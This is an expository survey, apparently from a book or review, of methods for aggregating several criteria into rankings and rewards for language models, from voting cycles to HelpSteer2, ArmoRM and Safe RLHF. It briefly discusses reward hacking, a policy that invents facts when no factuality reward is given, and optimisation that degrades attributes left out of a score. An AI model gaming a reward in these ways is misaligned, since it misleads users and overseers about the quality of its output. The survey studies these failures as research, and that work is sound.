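The simplest democratic rule is a majority vote on each pair of models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how it fails with data from HELM, a project that evaluates language models on several metrics. The models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. These are the results of three of them in formal logic, with the rank on each metric in brackets:

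| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 (1) | 0.49 (3) | 1.17 (2) |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 (2) | 0.32 (1) | 2.00 (3) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 (3) | 0.41 (2) | 1.00 (1) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so majority voting across the three criteria produces a cycle and no best model.

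Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This figure overstates how common the problem is, because they searched every combination of three models and three of the six metrics, tens of thousands per subject. In a broader test with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, but most of the model sets had only three to five models. With nine models and three metrics, it gave a consistent ranking in 80% of cases.

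Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding a model can change the order of the others. To test this, Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original models swapped places. In world history, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two it pushed only Claude down the ranking for time.

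*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rules for combining rankings generally have to give up some of this independence to avoid dictators and vetoes. Many rules do so, but they can disagree. In an example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting rules produce three different winners.

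### Rankings with a single peak

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every combination of rankings, but real criteria may never produce the combinations that cause problems. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be arranged along a line so that each criterion ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. If the number of criteria is odd, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking and satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

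On the subject of human aging, for instance, a newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. These rankings are single-peaked with the older GPT-4 in the middle, and it beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics. For rankings of three models to be single-peaked, the middle model can't come last on any metric. In the formal logic example, every model comes last on one metric, so no ordering of the models makes the rankings single-peaked.

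Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics and found single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them (41%). The result depended heavily on the metrics:

| Metrics in the set | Combinations that were single-peaked in every subject |
|---|---|
| Only accuracy | 411 of 415 (99.0%) |
| At least one efficiency metric | 1,015 of 3,071 (33.1%) |

The accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match an answer to the correct one, so they hardly conflicted. Majority voting can also avoid cycles when rankings are not single-peaked. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, about 40% of the rankings for individual subjects were single-peaked, but majority voting worked for 81%.

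Nobody has shown how often rankings by fluency, coherence and accuracy are single-peaked. They would probably often be single-peaked if the scores are highly correlated. But a halo effect would also make the scores correlate, so a consistent ranking doesn't prove that the criteria were scored well.

If majority voting produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats all the others and, if none does, reporting a shortlist whose members each beat every model outside it. Across 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests, voting gave a complete ranking for 40, only a clear winner for 21, and a shortlist smaller than the full set of models for 18 of the remaining 19.

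### Comparable scores as another way out

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If scores on different criteria are comparable, a weighted sum with positive weights satisfies all the theorem's other conditions. It ranks models without cycles for any set of scores, and the order of any two models depends only on their own scores.

The formal logic example shows how much information rankings discard. The models answered multiple-choice questions, so the length metric gave GPT-3.5 a full vote over GPT-4 for answers that were on average about a sixth of a byte shorter. GPT-4 was 16 percentage points more accurate than Qwen1.5 and took 0.17 seconds longer. Almost any user who cares about correct answers would accept that delay, and the cycle disappears once someone states how much time a percentage point of accuracy is worth.

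However, someone has to justify these exchange rates and the assumption that the steps on each scale are equal. Evaluators sometimes avoid this by rescaling every criterion so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. The scale then depends on which models are in the comparison, so adding a very slow model can change the order of two others, which is the kind of instability that numerical scores were supposed to remove.

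### Optimising a score that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when the combined score, unlike those discussed so far, omits something that matters. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires decreasing another. An AI system keeps changing the world to raise a score that depends on only some of the attributes.

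If this process settles, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the score includes.

This outcome may or may not be worse than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold:

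1. Going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Diminishing returns can produce this condition, because further gains in one attribute eventually cease to be worth what they cost in others.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on the chosen level of utility.

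The result holds for any optimisation algorithm and any choice of omitted attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and space. The score includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

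Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the two omitted attributes at about 6.8 each, for a total utility of 17.6. As the system shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the score keeps rising, but utility rises only until it reaches 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls. If the omitted attributes can't go below zero, the process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and a total utility of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. If the omitted attributes could become strongly negative, the loss could be much greater.

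The theorem assumes that the attributes compete, as a confident tone may compete with honest expressions of doubt. But better grammar doesn't have to make an answer less accurate, and an omitted criterion may even improve if it benefits from the same changes as the scored criteria. The theorem also describes optimization without a time limit, so it shows what a score with omissions can lead to but not how soon. In practice, developers stop training at some point and often penalize large changes to the policy.

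For text, some omissions are unavoidable, such as bias that shows only across many outputs. Developers have to monitor these separately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three remedies:

- Hold the omitted attributes fixed. Any gain in a suitably chosen score is then a real gain. The difficulty is to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.
- Update the score regularly. At each update, the person includes the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the system may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.
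- Combine the two. The score includes the attributes with the highest and lowest return at that moment, and everything else stays fixed. With well-behaved preferences and constraints, repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

The usual penalty for moving too far from the starting policy resembles the first remedy, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones. Regular updates are easier to imitate, because developers can add a criterion to the score once they notice the text getting worse on it, but only if they measure more criteria than they reward.

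### Rankings that may decline to pick a winner

If nobody can justify weights or equal steps, an evaluator can report only the comparisons that don't depend on them. Garces Arias and colleagues do this with *generalized stochastic dominance*. It extends the test that left systems P and Q unranked to several criteria, some ordinal and some cardinal. System S dominates system T if

average of u(S) ≥ average of u(T) for every permissible u

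The function u converts a profile into a single value. It is permissible if it never gives a lower value to a profile that is at least as good on every criterion, and if it respects the size of differences on the cardinal scales. If some permissible functions rank S above T and others rank T above S, the method leaves the two systems unranked. The result is a front of systems that no other system strictly dominates. The front may contain anywhere from one system to all of them.

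Garces Arias and colleagues applied the method to continuations of 50 passages from Wikipedia and news articles. Each passage had one continuation by a human and five by Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Each of the five used a different way of choosing the next word from the model's probabilities. Two of the researchers rated the quality of the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing their source, and an automatic metric provided a third score.

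The human texts belonged to the front at the 5% significance level, which means that none of the five methods dominated human writing. Human writing was not necessarily the best. The finding is fragile, because it remains significant only if at most one of the 50 passages comes from a different population than the rest.

The study still relies on some aggregation. Its automatic metric is a harmonic mean of coherence, diversity and a measure of how predictable the text is, and the analysis treats differences in this metric as meaningful. The two human scores are overall ratings, which also combine several criteria.

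A partial ranking suits a developer who wants to discard clearly inferior systems before examining the rest. It doesn't provide the single number that ordinary reinforcement learning requires as a reward. For two individual answers with known scores, one dominates the other if it is at least as good on every criterion, so dominance doesn't rank answers on the Pareto front against each other.

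## Studies that learn the weights from overall judgements

Experts often set the weights in a weighted sum by hand, but the results are debatable. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. On average the two agreed only weakly (0.195, where 1 is perfect agreement). In 10 of the rubrics, the less necessary criteria tended to carry more weight.

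The alternative is to collect scores for each criterion and overall judgements of the same texts, and then fit a model that predicts the second from the first. If the overall judgement is a rating y, the model is

y ≈ w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Regression finds the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible in total. If people choose between answers A and B instead, the model predicts the probability that they choose A:

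P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) uses a language model to score text on hand-picked criteria, then fits the weights to human preferences by regression. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds the criteria automatically. Its criteria did about as well as an equal number of hand-picked ones, and better when it used more.

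Regression recovers the weights accurately if the overall judgement is a weighted sum. *Autorubric* (2026) used a set of marked student answers that did not state how many points each criterion was worth, and estimated those points from the total marks. For three of the four questions, the estimates were close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variance in the marks. For the fourth, they explained only 54%, partly because markers had given 13 students full marks without ticking any criterion.

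### How well equal weights predict

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) questioned whether fitting the weights was worth the effort. He presented evidence that weighted sums predict outcomes such as students' later grades better than human intuition does, even when nobody has optimised the weights, and he called equal weights "quite robust" for this purpose. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells one of his examples, which subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples.

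Equal weights work well only if each score is related to the outcome and the modeller knows the direction of that relation. In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reported that even random weights beat human judges if they had the right signs. The scores also need comparable scales, as Daniel Kahneman notes in a passage that Cook (2013) quotes in *Robustness of equal weights*. Otherwise a score from 0 to 100 would outweigh one from 1 to 5.

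Equal weights compare best with fitted weights when data are scarce or noisy. In *Model complexity*, Collins explains this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights introduce some bias, but fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample that don't recur in new data.

Correlated criteria also help. Suppose two scores with the same spread deserve weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but an evaluator weights them equally. The table shows how the evaluator's totals correlate with the ideal ones:

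| Correlation between the two scores | Correlation between equal-weight and ideal totals |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 |

The last row is realistic, because *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.60 among five criteria. When criteria are this correlated, equal weights rank most texts almost correctly, and the errors occur mainly in texts that are good on one criterion and bad on another.

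Recent tests with rubrics give mixed results on whether changing the weights helps. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and their verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined. Neither different weights nor grouping the criteria in a hierarchy brought consistent improvement. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compared equal weights with a benchmark's official weights and with weights that a small network had learned from labelled examples. Relative to equal weights, the official weights lowered accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. The learned weights raised it in nine and lowered it by 0.19 percentage points in the tenth. However, the network can overfit, and its test examples came from the same benchmark as its training examples.

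Official weights can work poorly because a weight multiplies the difference between two answers' scores on a criterion. An essential criterion with a weight of 5 adds only 0.1 to the gap between answers that score 0.90 and 0.92 on it. A minor criterion with a weight of 1 adds 0.7 if the answers score 0.2 and 0.9. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives two examples of problems with equal weights. Several style criteria can together outweigh factual correctness, and overlapping criteria can give credit for the same recommendation more than once.

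### HelpSteer2 and the negative weight on verbosity

Three designs from 2024 and 2025 apply fitted weights to generated text. In the first, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators in the US rate 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the five scores.

To combine the scores, the team searched for the weights that best separated good from bad answers in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts with one preferred and one rejected answer each. The overall judgements therefore came from the benchmark and not from the annotators who had scored the criteria. The team did this for reward models built on two different language models:

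| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

With these weights, the reward models were 88.8% and 92.0% accurate on RewardBench. Both figures are slightly inflated because the team chose the weights on the same tasks, but tuning only five weights limits overfitting.

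Annotators' scores for verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.06, so length hardly mattered to them either way, despite the negative weight. The weight means that if two answers are equally helpful, correct, coherent and complex, the wordier one gets the lower total. In the Llama version, two extra points for verbosity lower the total by 0.8, which cancels one extra point for correctness. The negative weight may also partly offset an error in the reward model, if the model scores long answers as more helpful than they are.

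For training, the team used only the first three scores, weighted 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45. A constant penalty on verbosity would have rewarded the policy for shortening answers that were already short.

A few months later, the group found that it did not need the weights. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five scores and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model was slightly more accurate on RewardBench (93.0% compared with 92.4%), although the five-score model did better on the hardest chat comparisons. The best model, at 94.1%, was the helpfulness-only model trained further on people's direct choices between answers. The next dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also consists of preferences.

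This result is limited evidence about the value of separate criteria. The annotators' guidelines described helpfulness as the overall quality rating, and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.943 with correctness scores. The other four scores could therefore add little to a prediction of which answer people prefer. A developer can still use them to see whether an answer failed because it was wrong or because it was confusing.

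### ArmoRM: different weights for each prompt

A fixed set of weights can't suit every prompt. Safety is important when someone asks about explosives but hardly matters for an algebra problem. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, a separate group from the HelpSteer2 team, therefore built a reward model called ArmoRM that chooses the weights for each prompt x. It works in four steps:

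1. A model based on Llama 3 8B predicts 19 scores, r₁ to r₁₉, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and the readability of code. It learned them from ratings in eight datasets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. A correction removes the influence of length by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

The team chose each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference set of answers.

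3. A small gating network reads the prompt, but not the answer, and produces 19 weights, g₁(x) to g₁₉(x). None is negative, and they add up to 1.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores:

R = g₁(x)r′₁ + g₂(x)r′₂ + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉

The gating network learned from ten datasets of paired answers, using the formula for P(A), where d is the difference between the two rewards multiplied by a scaling factor. For any one prompt, R is still a weighted sum, so a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another, and the network doesn't work as a gate despite its name.

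Like HelpSteer2's negative weight, the length correction subtracts verbosity from the total. But complete answers are often longer than incomplete ones, and the correction removes this legitimate link along with the bias.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it started from. These averages include an extra category, so they aren't comparable with HelpSteer2's percentages. Most of the gain came from hard chat comparisons, where the score rose from 65.1 to 76.8, and reasoning, where it rose from 86.4 to 97.3. The score on easy chat comparisons fell from 99.4 to 96.9.

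This comparison doesn't show whether prompt-dependent weights helped. ArmoRM also had the 19 scores, the length correction and additional training data, including 80,000 pairs from a mathematics dataset. The paper reports no version with fixed weights or without the length correction, so any of these changes could explain the gain.

ArmoRM is meant to let people see why an answer received its reward. They can do this for a single answer by listing each weight and score, but no single weight shows how much truthfulness counts in general. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the inside of reward models, keeps ArmoRM's 19 scores separate in its detailed analyses because any single set of weights would be misleading. Some of the 19 scores also nearly duplicate each other, such as helpfulness as rated by people in one dataset and by GPT-4 in another.

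### LLM-Rubric: predicting each person's satisfaction

Weights can also differ between people, as can the way they use a scale. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, therefore predict the satisfaction of individual raters. They studied conversations in which an AI system answers questions about Microsoft's cloud services:

1. GPT-3.5 answers nine multiple-choice questions about a conversation, each in a separate call. Eight concern criteria such as naturalness, citations, redundancy and conciseness. The ninth asks how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4.
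2. The method records the probability of every possible answer to each question, not just the most likely one.
3. All these probabilities go into a small neural network. Each layer uses weights W + Wᵃ, where W is the same for everyone and Wᵃ is an adjustment for rater a.
4. The network outputs the probability that this rater would choose each satisfaction score. As in G-Eval, the prediction is the probability-weighted average.

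Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings of 250 simulated conversations. They then tested it on 223 real conversations, which 13 of the 24 raters had held with the system. The error in the table is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual satisfaction.

| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same prediction every time | 0.82 | – |
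| GPT-3.5's satisfaction score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same score, adjusted for each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Network that also sees the rater's own scores on the eight criteria | 0.29 | 0.72 |

GPT-3.5's direct estimate of satisfaction was worse than a constant guess, and adding the eight criteria improved the prediction considerably. The size of the improvement is unclear because the errors and correlations are inconsistent. On the simulated conversations, a constant guess had an error of 0.82, and LLM-Rubric had an error of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.40. However, predictions with a correlation of r can't have an error below about 0.82 × √(1 − r²), which is 0.75 here. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, since it is the same on both measures.

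The last row suggests that poor scores from the LLM judge were a bigger obstacle than the rule for combining them. GPT-3.5's scores for redundancy correlated at only 0.03 with the raters' scores, and a current model would probably do better. The 0.72 may be somewhat inflated, though, because the same person scored both the criteria and overall satisfaction, which can cause a halo effect.

Hashemi and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The error rose from 0.42 to 0.60 without the adjustments for individual raters, and to 0.57 without the question about whether citations were present. Removing the question about redundancy made no difference, but GPT-3.5's answers to that question contained almost no information, and the questions about conciseness and efficiency covered similar ground, so this result doesn't show that users don't mind repetition.

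### Two nearly identical criteria

Overlap between criteria makes individual weights unreliable even when the model predicts well. Suppose two raters each give overall ratings to four texts that already have scores for helpfulness and correctness:

| Text | Helpfulness | Correctness | Overall (rater 1) | Overall (rater 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
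| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The ratings of the first three texts show only that the two weights add up to 1, so the split between them depends on the fourth. Rater 1's judgements give helpfulness a weight of 1 and correctness a weight of 0, and rater 2's give the reverse. Each set of weights fits its rater's judgements perfectly, and the two raters differ by one point on a single rating. For a new text rated 4 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, the first set predicts an overall rating of 4 and the second predicts 1.

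In larger samples, if two scores have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, this factor is 3, so an equally precise estimate would need nine times as much data. This may be why the weight on helpfulness was 0.65 in one version and 0.30 in the other. The two versions also predict scores with different language models, which could be another cause, but the difference isn't evidence that helpfulness matters half as much in one as in the other.

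Two methods from 2026 use the correlations between criterion scores to correct for overlap, without fitting to overall judgements. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) transforms the scores into uncorrelated quantities and weights those equally. Suppose three criteria have the same spread of scores, two of them have a correlation of 0.94, and the third is uncorrelated with both. Equal weights give the overlapping pair 67% of the total weight, and this method gives it 59%, so some double counting remains. *MatrixReward* (2026) calculates correlations across the answers it is currently comparing and lowers the weight of criteria that rank them alike. It then combines these adjusted weights with importance weights from the rubric, because correlations don't show which criteria matter.

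The practical benefit of such corrections is uncertain. *From Structure to Validity* tested the first method and found no consistent gain. Criteria that correlate with each other can also still be useful. In the consulting benchmark, each of the five correlated criteria contributed to the decision on whether a piece of work was acceptable.

### Overlooked errors and optimised policies

When raters overlook some of a text's faults, weights fitted to their overall judgements understate how much those faults matter. If raters take one point off a text for every factual error they notice, but notice only a third of the errors, the fitted weight will be about a third of a point per error. More ratings from the same people would make this estimate more precise, but no closer to one point. Raters miss many factual errors, especially in assertive text, so a reward fitted to their judgements is likely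 to undervalue accuracy.

In their work on LLM-Rubric, Hashemi and colleagues also tested the fact-checking metric FActScore, whose correlation with user satisfaction was only 0.22. Errors in the automatic fact-checking may explain part of this. But people who ask for technical help often cannot tell whether the answer is right, so a reward fitted to their satisfaction would give accuracy little weight.

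Training a policy on the fitted reward creates a further problem. The weights come from ordinary texts, in which criteria such as helpfulness and correctness mostly rise and fall together. As long as they do, it makes little difference in the four-text example which criterion gets the weight. But a policy can produce answers that look helpful and are wrong, and these would get full reward under rater 1's weights.

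Hashemi and colleagues warn that their predictions may become unreliable once developers design texts to score well on them. HelpSteer2 may be an example. After reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, a policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56, although correctness had the largest weight. The HelpSteer2 team suspects that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format of this test. Another policy, trained on good and bad answers chosen with the same weighted sum, scored 0.63, so the weights alone can't explain the drop.

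### LexReward: one reward model per criterion

Some recent systems set weights without fitting them to overall judgements. In *Co-Eval* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model generates up to five criteria from a task description and divides ten points among them. This needs no human ratings, but the weights are only as good as the model's assessment of how much each criterion matters.

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, trained a separate reward model for each of three criteria of Chinese legal writing: style, legal elements (such as the facts and statutes that a case requires) and the chain of reasoning. All three started from the same language model. To get a single reward model, the team added up the changes that training had made to its parameters:

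merged parameters = original parameters + changes for style + changes for elements + changes for reasoning

Cai and colleagues gave each set of parameter changes a coefficient of 1 instead of fitting the coefficients. The sets hardly overlapped, which suggested that adding them might work. But equal coefficients don't give each criterion an equal influence on the reward, because a neural network's output isn't a simple sum of its parameters.

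For style, the team measured how often a reward model preferred a genuine legal text to a generated one. For the other two criteria, it had the reward model select one of five answers and scored the selected answer on a legal benchmark:

| | Style | Legal elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or average answer | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Separate reward model | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
| Merged reward model | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |

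The merged model kept nearly all of the improvement for legal elements, about three fifths for style and just over a quarter for reasoning. Someone who tested it only on legal elements would conclude that merging loses almost none of the improvement.

Cai and colleagues then used the separate reward models to train one policy per criterion with reinforcement learning. Each of the three policies improved on its own criterion, most clearly on legal elements, where the score rose from 60.6 to 66.7. The experiment doesn't show how well a single policy would do if it had to satisfy all three criteria at once.

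## Training experiments with a few separate reward scores

Researchers have trained policies on two, three or four scores at once. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 combine the scores in different ways. Work from 2026 focuses on a later step, in which the algorithm converts the scores into a training signal and can change their weights without anyone intending it.

### Rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness

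Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a small model, T5-large, to answer ambiguous questions from passages supplied with each question. Crowdworkers marked the errors in its answers, and three reward models learned from these marks. The first gives each clause +1, or −1 if it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. The second gives each sentence +1, or −1 if it contains a fact that is wrong or that the passages don't support. The third scores the whole answer for completeness. The total reward is

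R = w₁ × (sum of relevance scores) + w₂ × (sum of factuality scores) + w₃ × completeness

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The algorithm receives each score at the end of the clause or sentence it concerns, so it can tell which part of the answer earned it.

The standard weights were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, but how much a criterion can contribute also depends on how many times it is scored. Factuality is scored per sentence and relevance per clause, so an answer with three sentences and six clauses can earn up to 1.5 for factuality and 1.8 for relevance, although factuality has the larger weight.

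Wu and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on people's overall preferences. Annotators preferred the three-reward policy's answers in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. Better reward models may be part of the reason. The completeness model matched people's preferences on 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the overall preference model.

The team then changed the weight on relevance and left the other two weights alone. The scores in the table come from the three reward models:

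| Weight on relevance | Clauses without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Lowering the weight on relevance improved factuality, even though the weight on factuality stayed the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward discourages the policy from using background material in the passages, making answers shorter but also less complete and less accurate. The reward models used to measure this effect had also trained the policy, so the result could have reflected reward hacking. The researchers therefore also read the answers to 30 questions, and saw the same pattern in 24.

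Removing a reward altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer, and the policy copied much of their content from the passages. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made up many facts, yet its relevance score was the highest of any version. This last result is a small practical example of the damage Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict when a score omits something important.

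Later evidence on steering a policy with weights is less encouraging. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automatic metrics scored each diagram on whether it followed the rules of the notation, how easy it was to understand and how well it matched a reference diagram. Across 48 configurations, equal weights did better than giving one criterion three times the weight of each of the others. The extra weight didn't improve the chosen criterion, and it could make the policy collapse into a narrow range of poor diagrams.

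The two studies may have had different results because of what each policy was able to change. T5-large could easily use more or less of the passages, and this affected all three scores. Giving one criterion a larger weight can move a policy along a trade-off like this, but it helps little if the policy rarely produces text that scores better on that criterion.

### An adjustable penalty for harm

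Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated safety as a limit instead of giving it a fixed weight. Annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators also labelled an answer safe only if it posed none of 14 kinds of risk.

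A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings. A *cost model* C learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers get a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The ideal would be to maximise R while keeping C at or below zero for every answer, but no training method can easily guarantee this for every possible answer. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average:

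maximise average(R), subject to average(C) + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. To enforce it, the algorithm trains the policy to maximise

average(R) − λ × (average(C) + d)

and adjusts the penalty λ as training proceeds. While the average cost is too high, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the update as

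ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average(C) + d)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. It also divides the combined signal by 1 + λ. At any moment, then, the policy is training on a weighted sum, in which harmlessness has a weight of λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 1, the two criteria count equally, and if λ is 4, harmlessness has 80% of the weight.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Human evaluators found the result more helpful and less harmful than the original. The adjustable penalty balanced the two aims better than fixed weights did.

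Limiting the average cost instead of the cost of each answer allows a different kind of compensation, in which very safe answers to some users make up for a dangerous answer to another. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies the limit when d is 0. A gate would withhold the reward from the tenth answer regardless of the other nine.

Later papers have mostly tried to strengthen or simplify the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD,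 a successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

### A sum that requires every score to be good

A reward model trained on pairs of answers has no natural zero, and its scores have no upper limit. Adding several such scores therefore lets an extreme score on one criterion outweigh a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each score before adding it:

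u = ln σ(r₁ − ref₁) + … + ln σ(rₙ − refₙ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here refᵢ is the score of a reference answer that is good enough on criterion i. Under the usual model of preferences, σ(rᵢ − refᵢ) is the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference on that criterion. The total u adds the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to taking the logarithm of their product. If judgements of a given answer on different criteria are independent, u is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every criterion.

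Wang and colleagues compare two answers on two criteria, for example helpfulness and harmlessness:

| | Balanced answer | Uneven answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating the reference on criterion 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Probability of beating the reference on criterion 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sum of the untransformed rewards | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Probability of beating both references | **0.81** | 0.45 |

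Training on the untransformed sum does not favor either answer. Training with the transformation, and with a standard-strength penalty for moving away from the starting policy, multiplies the probability of the balanced answer relative to the uneven one by 1.8. A high score on one criterion can still partly make up for a low score on another, because ranking answers by the product of the probabilities gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean.

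The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Suppose one answer has a 0.99 probability of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 probability. Training on the untransformed reward raises the second answer's likelihood relative to the first by a factor of about ten, compared with only 1.01 for the transformed reward. A reward model can hardly distinguish two such answers, so training that strongly favours one of them mostly reinforces the reward model's errors.

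Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. The reference for harmlessness was a refusal such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the score that 15% of the starting model's answers exceeded. According to a separate evaluator model, at every strength of the penalty, policies trained on the transformed sum did better on the two criteria jointly than policies trained on the plain sum, which usually lost on one of them.

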